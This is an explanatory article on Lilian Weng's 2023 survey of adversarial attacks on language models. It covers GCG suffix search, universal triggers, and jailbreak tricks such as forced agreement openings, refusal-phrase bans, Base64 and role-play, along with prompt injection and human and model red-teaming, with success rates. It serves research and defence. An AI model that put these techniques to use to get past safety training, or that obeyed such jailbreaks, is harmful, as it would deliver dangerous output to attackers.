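# Lilian Weng's survey "Adversarial Attacks on LLMs" (Lil'Log, October 2023)

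## The post, its scope and its readers

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that offer LLMs train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime, and other people look for ways around the refusals. An adversarial attack is an input designed to make the model produce an output it should not. On 25 October 2023 Lilian Weng, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published "Adversarial Attacks on LLMs", a long review of the known attack methods.

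The post appeared on Lil'Log, the personal blog where Weng has kept what she calls her "learning notes" since 2017. Most of these notes are literature reviews with many formulas. This one has an estimated reading time of 33 minutes and lists 26 references.

According to 凤凰网科技's career profile *裸辞48小时后，北大才女翁荔入职OpenAI* (2026), Weng joined OpenAI in 2018 and first worked on a robot hand that learned to solve a Rubik's cube. From 2021 she led applied AI research, and after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 she built up the company's Safety Systems team. She therefore wrote about attacks as a defender, and the post opens by acknowledging her team's work on safe default behaviour. She became vice president in August 2024, announced her departure three months later and co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. In July 2026 she returned to OpenAI to work on using AI models to build better ones,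 as Constantin reported in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (2026).

Weng gives the spread of ChatGPT as her reason for taking up the subject. Research on these attacks had also just changed. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and co-authors found that the existing automated attacks on text were too weak to break safety-trained models reliably, and conjectured that better ones would succeed. That July, Zou and colleagues presented a better attack, GCG, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks*. GCG automatically searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a request when an attacker adds the string to it. The same month, Wei and colleagues proposed an explanation for why hand-written jailbreak prompts work.

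In *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later web page, Zou, Wang and colleagues recall a "gold rush" of research on attack and defence after their paper. Weng's post came three months into that rush. They also call GCG the first automated jailbreaking method. This is true only in a narrow sense, because Weng's review includes earlier programs that searched for inputs leading to toxic text, though from models such as GPT-2 that had not been trained to refuse.

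### Basic terms

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that it uses to compute these probabilities from its input.

Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text from the internet, some of it objectionable. They then give it safety training, often using people's ratings of its answers, so that it refuses harmful requests. Zou and colleagues note that researchers in this area call this process "alignment", in the narrow sense of preventing harmful content, although the word can also cover much broader efforts to fit AI systems to human values.

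Loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from a chosen target. If the target is a text y made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, and the input is x, the usual loss is the negative log-likelihood:

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

The loss is small when the model assigns the target a high probability. The gradient shows how quickly and in which direction the loss changes when the weights or the input change slightly. Developers use it in training to adjust the weights while the text stays fixed, whereas a gradient-based attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses it to adjust the input until a forbidden target becomes likely.

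An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can only replace a token with another or leave it alone. Weng gives this as the reason researchers had long considered text much harder to attack than images.

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so if the model gave every token in a passage a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Gibberish has a higher perplexity than ordinary prose. Automated searches for attacks tend to turn up gibberish, so a defender can look for prompts with high perplexity.

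### What the attacker can do, and what counts as success

A threat model sets out what an attacker can see and change. Weng assumes that attacks happen only at inference time, when the trained model is responding to inputs. The weights stay fixed, and the attacker controls only the input.

Weng distinguishes white-box from black-box access. A white-box attacker has the weights, the architecture and the training pipeline, though not necessarily the training data, and can therefore compute gradients. In practice, this means attacking models whose developers publish the weights. A black-box attacker can only send inputs to a service and see sampled outputs. An attack built on an open model sometimes also works on a closed one, which researchers call transfer, so keeping the weights private does not fully protect a model.

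What counts as a successful attack depends on the kind of model. A classifier f assigns a label to an input x. The attacker looks for an altered input x_adv that differs imperceptibly from x and yet gets a different label:

f(x) ≠ f(x_adv)

A classifier might correctly label a film review as positive, then label it negative after an attacker swaps one word for a synonym. The change must be small, because "negative" would be the correct label if the attacker had rewritten the review as a hostile one. A single comparison of labels is enough to check the result.

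A text generator doesn't output a class label, so an attack on one succeeds if its output y, sampled from p(y | x), breaks the safe behaviour that the developers built in. Unless a filter screens the input, it need not look harmless, because the attacker is usually the user and has no reader to deceive. The difficulty is in judging whether y is unsafe, which Weng writes takes either human review or a very high-quality classifier. Because the model samples its answers, the same input may also succeed once and fail the next time.

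Every attack success rate in this literature depends on the method used to judge the model's outputs. *Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual methods: human review, a program that searches for stock phrases of refusal, and evaluation by a second language model or a toxicity classifier. Zou and colleagues searched for refusal phrases, a method that counts any answer without one as a success, even if the answer is evasive or useless.

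Su (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks through Chain of Thought*, replaced the phrase search with Llama Guard, a language model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, and got lower success rates for GCG than the original paper had reported. Su also had far less computing power, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the stricter judge. Su also found that 93 of the 520 supposedly harmful requests in Zou and colleagues' test set (about 18%) fell outside all six of Llama Guard's categories of harm, a result that does not depend on computing power. Some of the "successes" on such a test may therefore be answers to questions that were not very dangerous.

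### Five kinds of attack

Weng sorts the attacks into five types and gives the access that each needs.

| Attack type | Access | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Token manipulation | Black-box | Changes a few tokens, for example to synonyms, while keeping the meaning |
| Gradient-based attack | White-box | Uses gradients to search for tokens that work |
| Jailbreak prompting | Black-box | Writes prompts, mostly by trial and rule of thumb, that get round safety training |
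| Human red-teaming | Black-box | People attack the model, with or without help from other models |
| Model red-teaming | Black-box | Another model generates the attacks, sometimes after special training |

The list works better as a reading guide than as a strict taxonomy. Token manipulation, gradient search and jailbreak prompting are techniques, while the two kinds of red-teaming differ in who attacks. A person who writes a jailbreak prompt during a red-teaming exercise therefore fits two of the categories.

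The access column is also only approximate. Under human red-teaming, Weng describes tools by Wallace and colleagues (2019) and Ziegler and colleagues (2022) that highlight the words that most influence the model's decision, so that a human attacker knows what to change. Both tools compute the highlights from gradients, so an attacker with black-box access could not use them in that form.

Dong and colleagues classify the same attacks differently. In their scheme, red-teaming supplies the harmful request, and a template gets it past the model's refusals. They group templates written by people with those found by gradient search, so GCG and hand-written jailbreak prompts fall under one heading, whereas Weng separates them. Her division is more useful for readers who want to know which attacks need open weights, while theirs makes it easier to see how attackers combine methods, which they often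 do in practice.

### What the post leaves out

Weng explicitly excludes both the extraction of training data or private information from a model and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data that a model learns from.

Weng's omission of extraction is slightly inconsistent with her own definition of a successful attack, which includes leaks of private information and training data. Research on jailbreaking and research on extraction also overlap. By Cakar's account, Carlini told the Harvard class that his group had been trying to get harmful instructions out of ChatGPT when it accidentally found a way to make the model emit memorised training data at 150 times the normal rate.

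The assumption of fixed weights excludes fine-tuning attacks as well as poisoning. In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker trains a model a little further on a small set of harmful examples, which removes its refusals. Dong and colleagues include these attacks in a separate section on training-time attacks. Fine-tuning attacks are possible with open models and with closed models whose owners sell fine-tuning as a service. The closed models fit neither of Weng's levels of access, because the customer can change the weights but never sees them.

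The post covers several other subjects briefly. Multi-turn conversations come up in a dataset of human red-teaming and in one variant of gradient search. The sections on attacks discuss images only as the output of image generators, not as a means of attack, although Carlini's earlier paper had already reported that attacks using altered images easily succeeded against models that accept image input. Agents, or models that use tools and act with some independence, get one short paragraph. It describes a study by Greshake and colleagues of prompt injection, which plants instructions in text that a model will read. The brief treatment is a little surprising, because Weng had published a 31-minute review of LLM agents four months earlier. Defences get a short closing section, where Weng says they need a post of their own.

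An academic survey from the same month, *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Shayegani et al., 2023), covers much of this missing material. It organises attacks by the system under attack, starting with text-only models and then multimodal ones, which also take inputs such as images. It then covers larger arrangements, such as groups of interacting agents, or federated learning, in which many parties train one model together. Shayegani and colleagues chose this order because language models differ from the older targets of adversarial research. These models are very large, generate text and keep track of context, and developers increasingly build them into bigger systems, so researchers have to work out again what counts as an attack on them.

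A related tutorial followed at the 2024 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Its summary, *Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2024), describes it as the "first comprehensive taxonomy" of such attacks. Weng makes no such claim for her post. She mostly considers a single prompt and a single response, and explains how particular algorithms work, often giving the formula that each one optimises. A reader in late 2023 could learn how GCG works from her post, but the academic survey was the better choice for an overview of everything that might go wrong with a deployed system.

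### Who has used it

Documented use of the post is modest. People also read blog posts without citing them, so the record doesn't show how many learned about adversarial attacks from this one.

Su cites the post in an introduction as the source for a list of attack types: token manipulation, gradient-based attacks, jailbreak prompting and red-teaming. Su merges Weng's two kinds of red-teaming into one and names original research papers beside most of the entries.

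Dong and colleagues do not cite Weng's post, though their survey resembles it. They too divide red-teaming into human and model, and under those two headings they discuss several of the same papers, including those on the tools by Wallace and Ziegler. Weng's name appears in their references once, as the last author of a 2023 paper by Markov and colleagues on detecting undesired content. Two surveys of the same small literature would probably overlap this much anyway, so the resemblance is no evidence that one drew on the other.

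A personal website has a Chinese translation, *大语言模型的对抗性攻击*, which credits Weng and gives the original date and a last update of 6 December 2024. Another personal site has short study notes in English that list the post as their first reference.

University teachers seem to prefer the primary papers. Vakanski (2024), *Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, is a lecture for a course on adversarial machine learning, built around Zou, Greshake and Wei. A Swarthmore course in autumn 2026 assigns Zou and Greshake for its class on jailbreaks and prompt injection. At Harvard, the jailbreak class that Cakar attended assigned research papers, part of a security textbook and a RAND Corporation report on protecting model weights. The schedule for that course, Barak (2025), *CS 2881R*, lists a different Lil'Log post, Weng's 2024 review of reward hacking, for a class five weeks later. Reward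 hacking is the tendency of a model in training to exploit flaws in the way its developers score it.

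## Word substitution and gradient search

The first attacks in Weng's review swap words to fool classifiers and need no access to the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues (2018) wrote rules for the swaps by hand, such as changing "What" before a noun to "Which", and checked that the meaning survived by translating the text into another language and back. Weng expected such small weaknesses to disappear as models became more capable. She also lists EDA (2019), a set of random edits such as swapping or deleting words. It is an odd entry because its creators used the edits to enlarge training sets, which made classifiers more accurate.

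TextFooler (2019) and BERT-Attack (2020) choose the words more systematically. Both programs remove each word in turn and measure how the classifier's score for the correct label changes. As long as the predicted label stays the same, the importance of word wᵢ in text x is:

I(wᵢ) = f_y(x) − f_y(x without wᵢ)

Here f_y is the score for the correct label y. Suppose a classifier gives the review "A slow start, but a superb cast" a score of 0.80 for "positive". Removing "superb" lowers the score to 0.50, so that word has an importance of 0.30. Removing "start" might change the score by only 0.01, so the program tries to replace "superb" first. It skips very common words such as "a" because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

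To find replacements for a word, TextFooler takes the synonyms with the most similar word vectors and rejects any that change the part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much. BERT-Attack uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, to propose words that suit the context. This avoids synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, but a word that suits the context can still reverse the meaning, as when "terrible" replaces "superb" in front of "cast".

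Weng classes these attacks as black-box, but the importance formula requires the classifier's scores, and she defines a black-box attacker as one who sees only sampled outputs. If a service returned only the words "positive" and "negative", removing a single word would usually not change what the attacker sees.

### Getting a gradient from text

An attacker who has the weights can find how every part of the input affects the loss with a single backward pass through the model, the calculation that produces gradients, instead of removing words one at a time. But a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and replacing one token with another is never a small change.

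A language model's first layer turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and everything the model computes after that changes smoothly with those numbers. Zou and colleagues remark that attacking the embeddings directly is relatively trivial. However, the altered embeddings usually match no real token, and public chatbots accept only text. A useful attack therefore has to end in real tokens, and researchers found two ways to do this.

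GBDA, by Guo and colleagues (2021), searches over probabilities instead of tokens. For each position i it keeps an adjustable number θᵢⱼ for every token j in the vocabulary, and turns these numbers into probabilities with the Gumbel-softmax formula:

π̃ᵢ(j) = exp((θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ)/τ) / Σᵥ exp((θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ)/τ)

The g terms are random noise from the Gumbel distribution, added to imitate drawing a token at random. The temperature τ controls how evenly the weight is spread across tokens. If three tokens have noisy scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights at τ = 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%, while at τ = 0.1 the top token has more than 99.9%. GBDA uses these weights to average the token embeddings and feeds the result to the model. Because this average changes smoothly with θ, ordinary gradient descent can adjust θ. Two extra loss terms penalise text that is improbable or strays too far from the original meaning.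 The method can replace tokens but can't easily insert or delete them.

HotFlip, by Ebrahimi and colleagues (2018), keeps the real text and uses the gradient to guess what a swap would do. It represents each position as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the current character (later methods use tokens). Replacing a with b moves the 1 from a to b, so the first-order estimate of the change in loss is:

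ΔL ≈ ∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

One backward pass gives this estimate for every possible swap at every position. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly from a to b, which it often doesn't.

In the example of the film review, suppose the attacker wants the label "negative", which currently has a probability of 20%. The attacker's loss is −log(0.20), or about 1.61. The figures for three possible swaps might be:

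| Swap | Estimated change in loss | Exact change in loss | Probability of "negative" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" to "lavish" | −0.8 | −0.2 | 24% |
| "slow" to "sluggish" | −0.5 | −0.6 | 36% |
| "cast" to "crew" | +0.1 | +0.3 | 15% |

An attacker who relies on the gradient estimates alone changes "superb", but running the model once on each candidate shows that changing "slow" works better. Neither swap has flipped the label yet, so the search continues from the new sentence. Most of the progress from HotFlip to GCG came from better ways of combining the quick gradient estimates with the slower check of running the model.

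### Triggers that work on any input

Wallace, whose highlighting tool for human attackers dates from the same year, and co-authors applied the estimate to a harder problem in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019). They looked for a short sequence of tokens t that would cause the same error when attached to any input x:

minimise over t: the average over x of L(ỹ, f(t + x))

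Here ỹ is the wrong label the attacker wants. The program averages the gradient over a batch of inputs and estimates the effect of every token in the vocabulary with one large matrix multiplication. It can also keep several candidates at once and score each by its actual loss instead of the estimate. For text generators, the loss is lower when the output resembles a set of undesirable texts. Weng notes that just 30 hand-written tweets gave decent results.

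*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports a later test in which a five-token trigger cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and a ten-token trigger cut it to 0.4%. Random guessing between the two labels would have been right about half the time, whereas the triggers made the classifier label nearly every positive review as negative.

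Triggers built on one model also worked on others. Weng thinks they probably exploit biases in the training data, which would explain why they still work on models with a different architecture or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). This fits the conclusion of Wallace and co-authors, who point out that the models they attacked had been trained on the same dataset. They left triggers for unrelated models to future work.

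The triggers for GPT-2 were nonsense, which makes them easy for a perplexity filter to catch. Mehrabi and colleagues (2022) tried two ways to make triggers more natural in conversation. UAT-LM adds a term to the loss that favours probable token sequences. UTSC searches for single-token triggers, has a language model write whole messages from them, and selects among the messages by a classifier's toxicity rating. Weng reports that UAT-LM and the version of UTSC that picks the most toxic message both did about as well as the plain triggers, but that perplexity under GPT-2 was about 10⁷ for the plain triggers, 10⁴ for UAT-LM and 160 for UTSC. UAT-LM therefore still produced very strange text, and only UTSC came close to ordinary sentences.

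ARCA, by Jones and colleagues (2023), searches for the input and the output together. The user specifies a pattern, such as a harmless prompt about a celebrity that leads to a derogatory answer, and a function φ(x, y) scores how well a pair fits it. ARCA then looks for the pair that maximises:

φ(x, y) + λ log p(y | x)

The second term keeps the search to outputs that the model would plausibly produce. ARCA updates one token at a time. The probability that the model assigns to an output token depends on the text before it, not on the token's own embedding, so the gradient of this part of the score with respect to that embedding is zero. ARCA therefore computes this part exactly for the whole vocabulary in one forward pass of the model, and estimates only the token's effect on what follows. It also averages the gradient over several randomly chosen tokens, so the estimate depends less on the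 current token. Jones and colleagues used ARCA to find prompts that led GPT-2 and the similar GPT-J to produce toxic text.

### How GCG works

The parts of GCG therefore existed before July 2023. Zou and colleagues suggest that nobody had combined them into a reliable attack on chatbots partly because researchers were used to attacking classifiers. Those attacks had to preserve the meaning of the text, so researchers had little reason to try nonsense strings.

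GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and optimises a suffix added after it. The target is the opening of an answer that agrees to the request and repeats it, on the assumption that a model that has begun to comply will usually continue (the next section explains why). The loss is the negative log-likelihood of that opening, given the request and the suffix. Zou and colleagues rejected using a complete harmful answer as the target because it would fix one wording among many and suit only one request. They also rejected using only the first word of agreement, because the resulting suffix could change the subject and lead the model to agree to something harmless.

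Each step of the search has three parts:

1. For every position in the suffix, the program computes the gradient and shortlists the tokens that it estimates would lower the loss most.
2. It draws a random batch of single-token swaps from the shortlists of all positions.
3. It runs the model on each swap in the batch, computes the exact loss and keeps the best.

In the paper's experiments, the suffix had 20 tokens, each position had a shortlist of 256 tokens, and each batch had 512 swaps. Weng puts a typical vocabulary at around 10,000 tokens, which gives about 200,000 possible swaps per step. The shortlists contain 5,120 of these, and the program tests 512, about 0.25% of the total. A full run of 500 steps makes about 256,000 tests, while there are around 10⁸⁰ possible suffixes. The gradient only has to make a random draw from the shortlist much better than one from the vocabulary, even if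 it doesn't identify the best swap.

AutoPrompt, a 2020 method for finding useful prompts, already shortlisted replacements and then checked them exactly. It chose one position in advance and tested replacements only there, whereas GCG tests swaps across the whole suffix with the same number of model runs. In her one sentence on AutoPrompt, Weng says it uses the same search as the universal triggers, so readers of her post cannot see how similar AutoPrompt is to GCG.

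To make one suffix work on many requests, the program starts with a single request and adds the next only when the current suffix succeeds on all the earlier ones. At each step it sums the gradients and losses for every request included so far. Zou and colleagues found that adding requests gradually worked better than optimising for all of them from the start. The program can also sum across several models if they share a tokenizer.

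### Results on open models

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on two open models. Vicuna-7B is a version of Meta's LLaMA trained further on conversations with ChatGPT, and Llama-2-7B-Chat is Meta's own chatbot, with more thorough safety training. The figures below are success rates in percent.

| Model and method | Exact harmful text | One request, its own suffix | 100 new requests, one shared suffix |
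|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, GBDA | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 98 |
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 88 | 99 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GBDA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 35 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG | 57 | 56 | 84 |

On Vicuna, AutoPrompt got the model to comply nearly as often as GCG did, so the earlier method was already enough to break a weakly protected chatbot. Searching all positions helped more on Llama-2, where one suffix optimised on 25 requests and tested on 100 others did better than suffixes tailored to each request. Perhaps the variety of requests kept the search from settling on suffixes that suited only one target's wording.

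### Whether the suffixes transfer

The result that drew most attention was that suffixes built on open models also worked on commercial ones. Zou and colleagues tried theirs on 388 new requests, with these success rates in percent:

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two suffixes built on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
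| Suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco (another open chatbot) | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of several suffixes succeeds | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

In the last row, the attacker got several tries per request, and for PaLM-2, Google's model, each try also included eight sampled answers. The paper's overview gives slightly higher figures, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. All of these models date from 2023, and the researchers warned the companies before publishing, so the figures are now out of date.

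Weng calls the transfer "non-trivial" and explains it by noting that Vicuna learned from GPT-3.5's answers, which is essentially distillation (training one model on another's outputs). She concludes that the attack on GPT-3.5 "works more like white-box attack". Zou and colleagues make the same point more cautiously and propose testing it by distilling other commercial models.

The figures from Zou and colleagues only partly support Weng's distillation explanation. As she would expect, success rates on Claude 2 were very low, although Zou and colleagues suspect that a content filter in front of Claude also contributed. But suffixes built on Vicuna alone did as well on GPT-4 as on GPT-3.5, and nearly as well on PaLM-2, though Vicuna is not known to have been distilled from Google's model. Distillation may have helped the suffixes transfer to GPT-3.5, but they worked much less often there than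 on Vicuna itself. In a white-box attack on Vicuna, one suffix succeeded on 98% of new requests, against 34% on GPT-3.5.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, questioned how general the transfer was. They rebuilt suffixes with the same combinations of source models, three for each combination, and tried them on 13 open models. They used Llama Guard to judge the answers and counted only the increase in harmful ones over the same requests without a suffix. Some suffixes transferred to Guanaco-7B and to another open chatbot, MPT-7B-Chat. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, one Gemma model and one Starling model, the average increase was zero. Suffixes did not transfer even between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2.

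The resistant models' developers had all used preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. Models trained only to imitate sample answers were much easier to attack. Meade and colleagues made one by training a base model on Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses. It refused ordinary harmful requests almost as reliably as the original, but GCG broke it within a few steps.

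This doesn't refute Weng. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Distillation from GPT-3.5 would produce that pattern, although the companies might have patched either model by then. Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes for the resistant models, not that none exist. They stopped their searches after 24 hours, and many searches on resistant models had not succeeded even on the model under attack.

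More direct evidence came later. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that training one open model on another's harmless answers made attacks built on the first more likely to work on the second. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, found that suffixes do transfer, but unevenly. Success depends on the model, the request and the suffix, and transfer between two models can be easier in one direction than the other. Weng was probably right that distillation helps, but her post could easily have led readers in 2023 to expect more dependable transfer than there is.

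### The target is only a proxy

GCG's loss measures the probability of a fixed opening, not the harmfulness of the answer, and a model can produce that opening and then answer harmlessly. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, show a case in which GCG raised the probability of the desired opening above 60% and the model still completed its answer harmlessly. They call the objective inconsistent because a lower loss does not always mean a stronger attack. Counting any answer without refusal phrases as a success hides this problem. The fixed opening is also not adapted to how a particular model tends to phrase its answers.

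Geisler and colleagues replaced the fixed opening with an objective based on how harmful a judge model rates the target model's actual answers. GCG's success rate rose on every open model they tested and roughly doubled on some. A low success rate under the old objective can therefore reflect a weak attack instead of a robust model. A weak attack may partly explain the resistance that Meade and colleagues found in Llama-2, since the new objective did clearly better on that model. But the search now optimises against the judge, so any answer that the judge wrongly rates as harmful counts as progress.

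## Jailbreak prompts and red-teaming

People have posted jailbreak prompts on social media since the release of ChatGPT. To explain why they work, Weng relies on *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which traces their success to two weaknesses in safety training.

### Why safety training fails

Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. A prompt can set the first two aims against the third, a conflict Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. For example, an attacker can ask the model to begin its answer with words of agreement. The model tends to comply because the instruction looks harmless, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows such words. An attacker can also forbid the usual phrases of refusal, ask for a style that doesn't suit the model's formal refusals, or have the model play a character with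 its own rules.

The other weakness, mismatched generalisation, arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may read a request in a cipher or a rare language without having learned to refuse such requests. Attackers can also split sensitive words into pieces, hide the request among unrelated ones or ask for an unusual output format. Weng mistakenly describes Pig Latin as replacing sensitive words with synonyms. Pig Latin rearranges the letters of a word, and Wei and colleagues list the two tricks separately.

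They tested 30 methods, including the unaltered request as a control, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Their main test set had 32 requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, so the developers had already had a chance to train against them. The researchers read the answers themselves and counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality. These are some of the success rates in percent:

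| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3 | 0 |
| Required opening of agreement | 22 | 0 |
| Ban on phrases of refusal | 25 | 16 |
| Request and answer in Base64, a way of encoding data as text | 34 | 38 |
| A popular role-play prompt | 75 | 0 |
| A combination of several tricks | 94 | 81 |
| Any of 28 attacks succeeds | 100 | 100 |

With only 32 requests, each one changes the success rate by about three percentage points. But the same combination also succeeded on 93% of 317 further requests for GPT-4 and 87% for Claude, and the researchers had not seen these requests while designing the attacks.

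Two control experiments support the idea of competing objectives. When Wei and colleagues told GPT-4 to begin its answer with a plain greeting instead of agreement, the attack's success rate fell from 22% to 6%. When they reversed the ban on refusal phrases, the rate fell from 25% to zero. Claude resisted every role-play prompt, and even refused a harmless request in that form, but other tricks still worked, which shows the limits of training against one kind of trick.

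Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not solve either problem. Competing objectives come from the training objective, which rewards good answers but penalises departures from the model's pretrained behaviour. Mismatched generalisation may get worse with scale, because a more capable model can understand more kinds of disguised request. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand the Base64 requests, while GPT-4 answered a third of them. The researchers conclude that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

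Their results also include a case in which the larger model did better, with the popular role-play prompt working on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% of those to GPT-4. Scale seems to remove some vulnerabilities and introduce others, which is enough to support their claim that scale alone won't fix these failures. They could not inspect the training of these closed models, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood, and refines the two categories by the kinds of language that each stage of training covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence of mismatched generalisation.

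### Why the first words matter so much

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, offer a more precise explanation of why an opening of agreement works, for GCG as well as for hand-written prompts. They compared safety-trained models with the base models that developers had started from, and measured how much the two differed at each token of a harmful answer. Their measure was the KL divergence:

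KL(p‖q) = Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the two models give to v as the next token. The divergence is zero if the models agree completely. Qi and colleagues found a large divergence at the first few tokens and a much smaller one after that. Safety training had mainly taught the models how to begin a response. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, opened with one of two stock phrases in 96% of its responses to harmful requests.

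The probability of a harmful answer h is the probability of its first token multiplied by that of the rest:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Suppose these two factors are 0.5 and 0.8 in the base model, so their product is 0.4. If safety training lowers the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the product falls to 0.0008 and the model looks safe. But if an attacker can secure the first token another way, only the second factor applies, and it is still 0.8.

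Qi and colleagues tested this by supplying the start of a harmful answer themselves. Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give harmful output in 42% of cases when they supplied five tokens and 57% when they supplied forty. Starting the answer with a suitable refusal had the opposite effect. In the Llama-2 base model, which has no safety training, it reduced the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests from 69% to 2%.

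Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. People who write sample answers do not start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is not penalized for what would have followed.

After Qi and colleagues trained the model further on 256 examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer, the success rate with five supplied tokens dropped from 42% to 3%, and GCG's success rate on Zou and colleagues' test set dropped from 66% to 19%. Shallow training therefore accounts for much of GCG's success, though apparently not all.

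Later researchers have pursued the same idea. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activations mark a harmful answer more clearly as the answer gets longer, but that the signal is easy to read only at the special tokens that normally open the model's turn. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that, at positions 20 to 100 of an answer, suppresses unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training.

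### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, someone other than the user plants the instructions, and the user may be the victim. Weng places the study by Greshake and colleagues among the jailbreak prompts. She reports from it that the attacker may only have to state a goal, because the model can work out the method, and that risks such as phishing and the theft of private information grow as a model gets access to more tools and data.

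### Human red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its failures. In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018, cited by Weng as 2019) built an interface that helps trivia enthusiasts write questions that a question-answering program gets wrong. The interface highlights influential words and shows the program's top five guesses. In live matches between people and computers, the computers regularly failed on these questions, even though they looked ordinary to people.

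Ziegler and colleagues gave a similar tool to people looking for mistakes in a classifier of violent text. Their tool also used BERT-Attack to suggest replacements and sorted them by how much each would lower the classifier's score. Weng reports that the tool cut the time per example from 20 minutes to 13.

Researchers have used crowdworkers to find failures in chatbots. Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (2021) contains more than 5,000 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to make chatbots say something unsafe. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes 38,961 attacks collected at Anthropic. About 50 of the 324 crowdworkers produced some 80% of these attacks, so the data mostly reflect the ideas of a few dozen people.

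At each turn the attacker saw two answers and chose the more harmful one. Ganguli and colleagues used these choices to train a preference model, which scores answers for harmlessness, and compared four kinds of chatbot at three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters:

- a plain language model;
- a model whose prompt contained examples of good behaviour;
- a model with rejection sampling, which writes 16 answers and keeps the two that the preference model rates least harmful;
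- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to get high scores from the preference model.

Weng reports that only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, but she does not mention that the models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack at every size. These models often resisted attacks by giving evasive answers.

The RLHF result and Wei and colleagues' argument about scale can both be right. Ganguli and colleagues measured crowdworkers' average success in short, ordinary conversations, while Wei and colleagues tested whether at least one of many specialised tricks would work. A larger model can refuse more of the ordinary attempts and still be vulnerable to a trick that is too complex for a smaller model to follow.

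### Model red-teaming

Human attackers are expensive, and Weng notes that their work is hard to scale up. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, replaced them with a program that repeats three steps:

1. A red-team model writes a question x.
2. The target model, a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, gives an answer y.
3. A classifier trained on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data estimates the probability r(x, y) that the answer is offensive.

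They compared four ways of producing the questions. The simplest was to ask the red-team model for a list of questions without giving it any examples. Of the half a million questions this produced, 3.7% (more than 18,000) drew an offensive reply.

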